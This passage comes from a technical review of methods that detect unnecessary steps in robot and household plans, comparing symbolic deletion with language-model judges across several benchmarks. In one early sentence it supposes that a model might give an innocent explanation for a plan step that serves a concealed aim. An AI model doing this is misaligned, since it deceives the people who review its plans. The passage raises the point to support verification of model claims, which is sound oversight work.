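Deletion is fast and predictable. The shortened plan still passes VAL, and the language model can't introduce new errors. If people have tested the task model, there is little reason not to delete the robot's trip to the archive and back.

Deletion relies entirely on the task model, so if a precondition is missing, it can remove a step the plan needs, such as unlocking the office. The formal goal may be incomplete too. Guan and colleagues mention an instruction to heat a potato before mashing it. If the goal requires only that the potato be mashed, the heating step can be deleted even though the user asked for it. Guan and colleagues' household tests included some ordering instructions that the available facts could not express. All of GPT-4's plans followed the requested order, although not every plan could run. A written plan can therefore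 contain part of the request that is missing from the formal task.

GAVEL handles one common case by treating cupboard closing as a separate safety rule. A support analysis that considered only the goal would mark the closing steps as removable, so the analysis would also need to include that rule.

Asking the language model can reveal such omissions, but its answer is not proof. A model can give a fluent reason for a pointless step, or drop a useful one just because it was questioned. It could also give an innocent explanation for a step that serves a concealed aim. The question should therefore be neutral and ask which fact the step supplies and what depends on that fact, since people or programs can check the answer.

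| Answer about the step | How to check it |
|---|---|
| "The office must be open before the robot enters" | Compare the `move` action with the description of the building |
| "The user wanted a picture of the lab" | Look for this in the original request |
| "It is a precaution in case the label is wrong" | Ask the user whether the precaution is worth its cost |
| "It has no purpose" | Delete the step and run VAL again |

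If the first answer is right, the task model needs correcting, and VAL should recheck any plans it has already passed. The second answer may require a new goal fact. Neither change should take effect just because the language model proposed it, because an invented goal could make a needless photograph look justified.

Asking the language model about every step would be slow, and many answers would be trivial. As a compromise, the system can delete obvious round trips automatically if people have checked the task model, and ask about everything else. Asking is especially important for steps that unlock, inspect, record or clean up, because a formal task can easily omit the reason for them. The system should keep the original plan and a list of every step it deletes. If the same kind of step keeps appearing in that list, someone can check whether the language model is adding unnecessary steps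 or the task model is missing a requirement.

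## Language models as judges of unnecessary steps

A language model can also label steps in a plan as unnecessary. It takes the plan and the goal in ordinary language, so nobody has to write PDDL.

### Judging household demonstrations

Hariharan, Dongre and colleagues (2025), in *Plan Verification for LLM-Based Embodied Task Completion Agents*, tested this on 100 episodes from TEACh, a dataset of household chores that people carried out by controlling an agent in a simulated home. The plans were therefore records of what people did, not plans written by language models. They contained 1,408 actions and many mistakes, such as picking up a remote control while cooking or switching off a microwave that was not on. The researchers labelled the unnecessary and missing actions by hand.

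The judge had to explain what each action did in turn, tag any that the goal did not need, and list missing steps at the end. In a second experiment, another language model revised the plan using these comments and returned it to the judge, for up to five rounds. In the table, recall is the share of labelled errors that the judge found, and precision is the share of its flags that were correct. The ranges cover four revising models.

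| Judge | Recall, one pass | Recall, repeated | Precision, one pass | Precision, repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80% | 85–90% | 93% | 80–91% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 74% | 84–89% | 90% | 96–99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 74% | 75–81% | 85% | 89–93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 68% | 62–68% | 100% | 98–100% |
| Hand-written rules | 22% | – | 71% | – |

Repetition raised recall by about five points on average, but the effect varied by model. Gemini improved on both measures, o4-mini found more errors but also raised more false alarms, and DeepSeek-R1 did not improve. In 96.5% of cases, the judge stopped raising objections within three rounds, but this does not mean it had found every error. DeepSeek-R1 stopped with about a third of the errors still unflagged.

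All the judges did far better than the hand-written rules, but the study did not include action elimination or any other symbolic search for removable steps. Its scores also combine unnecessary actions with missing ones, so they do not separately measure how well the judges found unnecessary steps.

Some false alarms concerned preparation that the task needed, and others concerned objects with the same name. In one episode, a person setting a table picked up a plate, put it on the table, and then picked up a second plate. The judge marked the second pick-up as redundant. The record used the name "Plate" for both objects, whereas a formal plan would have given them separate names, such as `plate1` and `plate2`. A validator would then have shown that deleting the step leaves the table without its second plate.

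The judges also missed inefficiencies that spanned many steps, such as picking up an object long before using it. A symbolic search might not flag these either, because if the task needs the object, the pick-up has to be moved rather than deleted.

Precision would probably be lower on plans with fewer unnecessary actions. If one in five of the human actions were unnecessary, a judge with 80% recall and 93% precision would wrongly flag about 1.5% of the necessary ones. With the same recall and rate of wrong flags, its precision would fall to about 74% if only one action in 20 were unnecessary, which is roughly the upper bound for the language models' valid plans in the test with hidden task models.

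Hariharan and colleagues acknowledge that their labels involve subjective judgment. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, check and enforce safe behaviour in AI agents. They rated 12 as having a high risk of bias, apparently including Hariharan and colleagues' study. Typical reasons were tests in a single domain and unmeasured effects.

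### Questions with exact answers

A program can work out the answers to the justification questions in *ACPBench* from a PDDL task model, so the labels aren't subjective. Each question describes a task and a valid plan in English and asks whether one step, or two adjacent steps, can be removed. There are 130 yes/no and 130 multiple-choice questions from 13 domains.

In *ACPBench Hard*, Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025) made the task harder by asking for the simplified plan itself. A program accepts the answer if it is a valid plan made by removing at least one step from the original and keeping the rest in order. The table gives the scores on all three versions.

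| Model | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Writing the shorter plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 90% | 87% | 59% |
| o1-preview | 88% | 89% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% | 54% |
| o1-mini | 80% | 84% | 44% |
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 70% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 68% | 44% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 45% | 22% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | – |

DeepSeek V3 scored highest at writing the shorter plan, at 65%, and GPT OSS 120B scored lowest of the large models, at 5%. Some of these failures had causes other than missing unnecessary steps. In several cases, Llama 3.1 405B wrote a valid, shorter plan that was not made from the original steps, and in others it changed their order. Kokel and colleagues also limited most answers to 1,000 tokens (pieces of words), and those from the GPT OSS models to 4,000, which may have hurt models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer.

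The scores also depend on the prompt. GPT-4o answered 88% of the yes/no questions correctly with two worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step, but only 59% with neither. Giving DeepSeek V3 the task in PDDL instead of English raised its score for writing the shorter plan from 65% to 74%. However, anyone who has the PDDL can get the exact answer from a validator. Testing each step and each adjacent pair in the robot's seven-step plan takes 13 short runs.

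Training helps a great deal. *ACPBench* reports training an 8-billion-parameter model on questions from eight of the domains. The model then correctly answered 98% of the yes/no questions and 80% of the multiple-choice questions in the five domains it had not seen. Before training, it had scored 42% and 16%.

These questions are much easier for newer models. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested open models of up to 27 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families on the harder version of the benchmark. They used a statistical method from educational testing to estimate the difficulty of each of its eight kinds of question. Justification was the easiest, and they call it "near-trivial". They do not report a separate accuracy for it, and they did not test the latest proprietary models. On a related question, which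 asks for the first impossible step in a faulty plan, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 12B both scored 93%, compared with 78% for o1-mini, the best score in Kokel and colleagues' tests.

Even a perfect score would leave two important abilities untested. First, the questions cover only one step or two adjacent steps. They include short detours like the robot's trip to the archive, but not the three latch steps on which action elimination failed, or a round trip through ten rooms. Second, every plan in the harder version contains something to remove, because Kokel and colleagues added superfluous steps to plans that had none. That version therefore does not test whether a model would leave a good plan unchanged or always delete something.

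### Knowing which steps depend on which

To judge whether a step is necessary, a model must identify what depends on it. *CaT-Bench* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) tests this ability with 2,840 yes/no questions about 57 cooking recipes, such as whether the dough must go on the baking tray before the cake goes on the cooling rack. The answers come from graphs in which people recorded how each recipe's steps depend on one another. Half of the questions concern dependent steps, and the rest concern steps that could happen in either order.

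When the models gave only an answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) at 0.60, where guessing gives about 0.5. When they also explained their answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best score at 0.73. Most of these models, which are now old, erred towards labelling independent steps as dependent. Without explanations, GPT-4o correctly labelled 92% of the dependent pairs but only 19% of the independent ones. Lal and colleagues suspect that the models treated the order of the steps in the recipe as a sign that the later one needs the earlier one. A judge with this bias would tend to keep unnecessary steps, because almost any step can seem to prepare for the next.

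Adding an explanation raised GPT-4o's score on the independent pairs to 57%, but the explanations were poor evidence that an answer was right. People rated them 3.84 out of 5 on average. The average fell to 2.93 when Lal and colleagues counted every explanation of a wrong answer as zero, which means that many wrong answers came with convincing reasons.

Recognising dependence would not be enough to find every unnecessary step, either, because the steps of a pointless detour also depend on each other.

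### A judge with a logical formula

*VerifyLLM* (2025) gives the judge some formal guidance. The system works as follows:

1. A language model translates the task description into linear temporal logic. A program checks the formula's grammar and, if necessary, asks for a new version up to three times.
2. The judge looks at each step of the plan together with the steps around it and the basic statements that occur in the formula, such as "heat water".
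3. It decides whether to keep the step, remove it, move it, or add a missing step before it.
4. The system goes through the revised plan again until nothing changes.

The formula has little influence on the result. For making tea, the example is

**F**(heat_water) ∧ **F**(add_tea) ∧ **F**(serve),

which requires each of the three things to happen at some point but does not specify an order. No model checker tests the plan against the formula. In effect, the judge receives a list of things that the task involves.

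The experiments compared household plans from very small language models with reference plans. A step is "extra" if it does not occur in the reference plan, so an extra step may still be needed.

| Version | Extra steps | Missing steps | Ordering errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plans from Llama 3.2 1B | 9.14 | 10.28 | 16.48 |
| Llama 3.2 1B as the judge | 9.13 | 11.18 | 15.12 |
| Claude as the judge | 8.32 | 10.17 | 9.47 |
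| Claude without the formula | 8.25 | 10.25 | 9.80 |

Claude greatly reduced the ordering errors but removed fewer than one extra step per plan on average, and it did slightly better at this without the formula. Llama 3.2 1B, which judged its own plans, removed almost none. This could be because it shared the planner's mistakes or because it is a much weaker model than Claude, and the experiment cannot separate these two explanations.

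Looking at a few steps at a time also has drawbacks. The system worked best with a window of five steps, with an F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.58 for three and 0.54 for seven. A detour longer than the window would be hard to recognise, because no window would contain both the robot's departure and its return. The judge also evaluates each step separately, so it might delete only half of a round trip, and no validator would report the fault.

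### What each approach can miss

A judge can use knowledge that is missing from the task model, such as that reading the sample's label or charging the battery is a sensible precaution. It also reads the written plan, so it can flag a step that the translator dropped. A symbolic test lacks this information, but its results are exact for its task model, whereas a judge's opinion is not guaranteed to be correct.

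A model's common-sense judgments about a plan are also least independent when the same model wrote the plan. A model that adds a photograph because it treats documentation as a necessary part of deliveries may well approve the photograph for the same reason. The TEACh study could not measure this effect because people had produced its plans, and the plans in *ACPBench* came from classical planners.

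The value of the symbolic test's exactness depends on who wrote the task model. Huang and colleagues had language models answer the benchmark's questions by writing a Python program that describes the task and works out the answer. On the question about the first impossible step, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy fell from 93% to 55%, and Gemma 4 12B's fell from 93% to 28%. Qwen's program worked through the task correctly in 325 of 1,040 cases, and its final answer was correct in all 325, so the difficulty was in writing the program. Ramani and colleagues found a similar loss with a model checker.

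If nobody has formalised the domain and there is only one plan to check, asking a strong language model directly is probably better than trusting a task model it has just written. The symbolic test is better for checking many plans in a domain with a tested task model, because it gives the same answer every time and can find large sets of unnecessary steps, on which no study has tested a language model judge.

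### Combining the two

A natural way to combine the two methods is to run the symbolic test first and have the judge review only the steps it flags. For the robot, the judge would get two questions, one about the trip to the archive and one about the photograph. Most valid plans would need no review, since at least 83% of the valid plans in the test with hidden task models had no removable steps. The judge could not delete the second plate in the table-setting example, because the symbolic test would never flag that step if the task model were correct. If the task model were missing the rule about locked rooms, the test would flag the unlocking step, but the judge could still keep it.

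This arrangement misses any step that the symbolic test wrongly marks as necessary, such as the photograph when the translation wrongly includes a goal for it. Catching such steps requires running both checks separately on the whole plan.

| Symbolic test | Judge | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removable | Unnecessary | The trip to the archive | Delete it |
| Removable | Necessary | Unlocking the office | Look for a missing precondition or goal |
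| Necessary | Unnecessary | The photograph, with an invented goal | Compare the goal with the user's request |
| Necessary | Necessary | Grabbing the sample | Keep it |

When the language-model judge and the symbolic validator disagree about whether a step is necessary, the disagreement is useful because either the judge or the task model must be wrong, and a person can check the step. Agreement is weaker evidence if the same language model wrote the task model and acts as the judge.

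The judge should give its opinion before it sees the symbolic result. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues asked models which facts could never become true in a task and gave them evidence from an exact search. Complete and correct evidence raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 55% to 70%. Evidence that the researchers altered to support a wrong answer lowered its accuracy to 23 points below its score without evidence. A judge that first sees a symbolic result labeling a step as removable might likewise drop a correct objection.

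None of these studies tested a judge that reviews the output of a symbolic search for removable steps. Hariharan and colleagues only suggest hybrid approaches as future work. The critic that Rosa and colleagues audited judged generated problem files, not plan steps.

Researchers could run a test with *ACPBench Hard*, which includes the PDDL files for each of its plans. They could delete one precondition from each domain file, run action elimination, and ask a judge whether each flagged step is necessary. They could then count how many of the flagged steps the judge keeps correctly and how many it keeps wrongly, and compare both counts with those for the judge alone and for action elimination alone.
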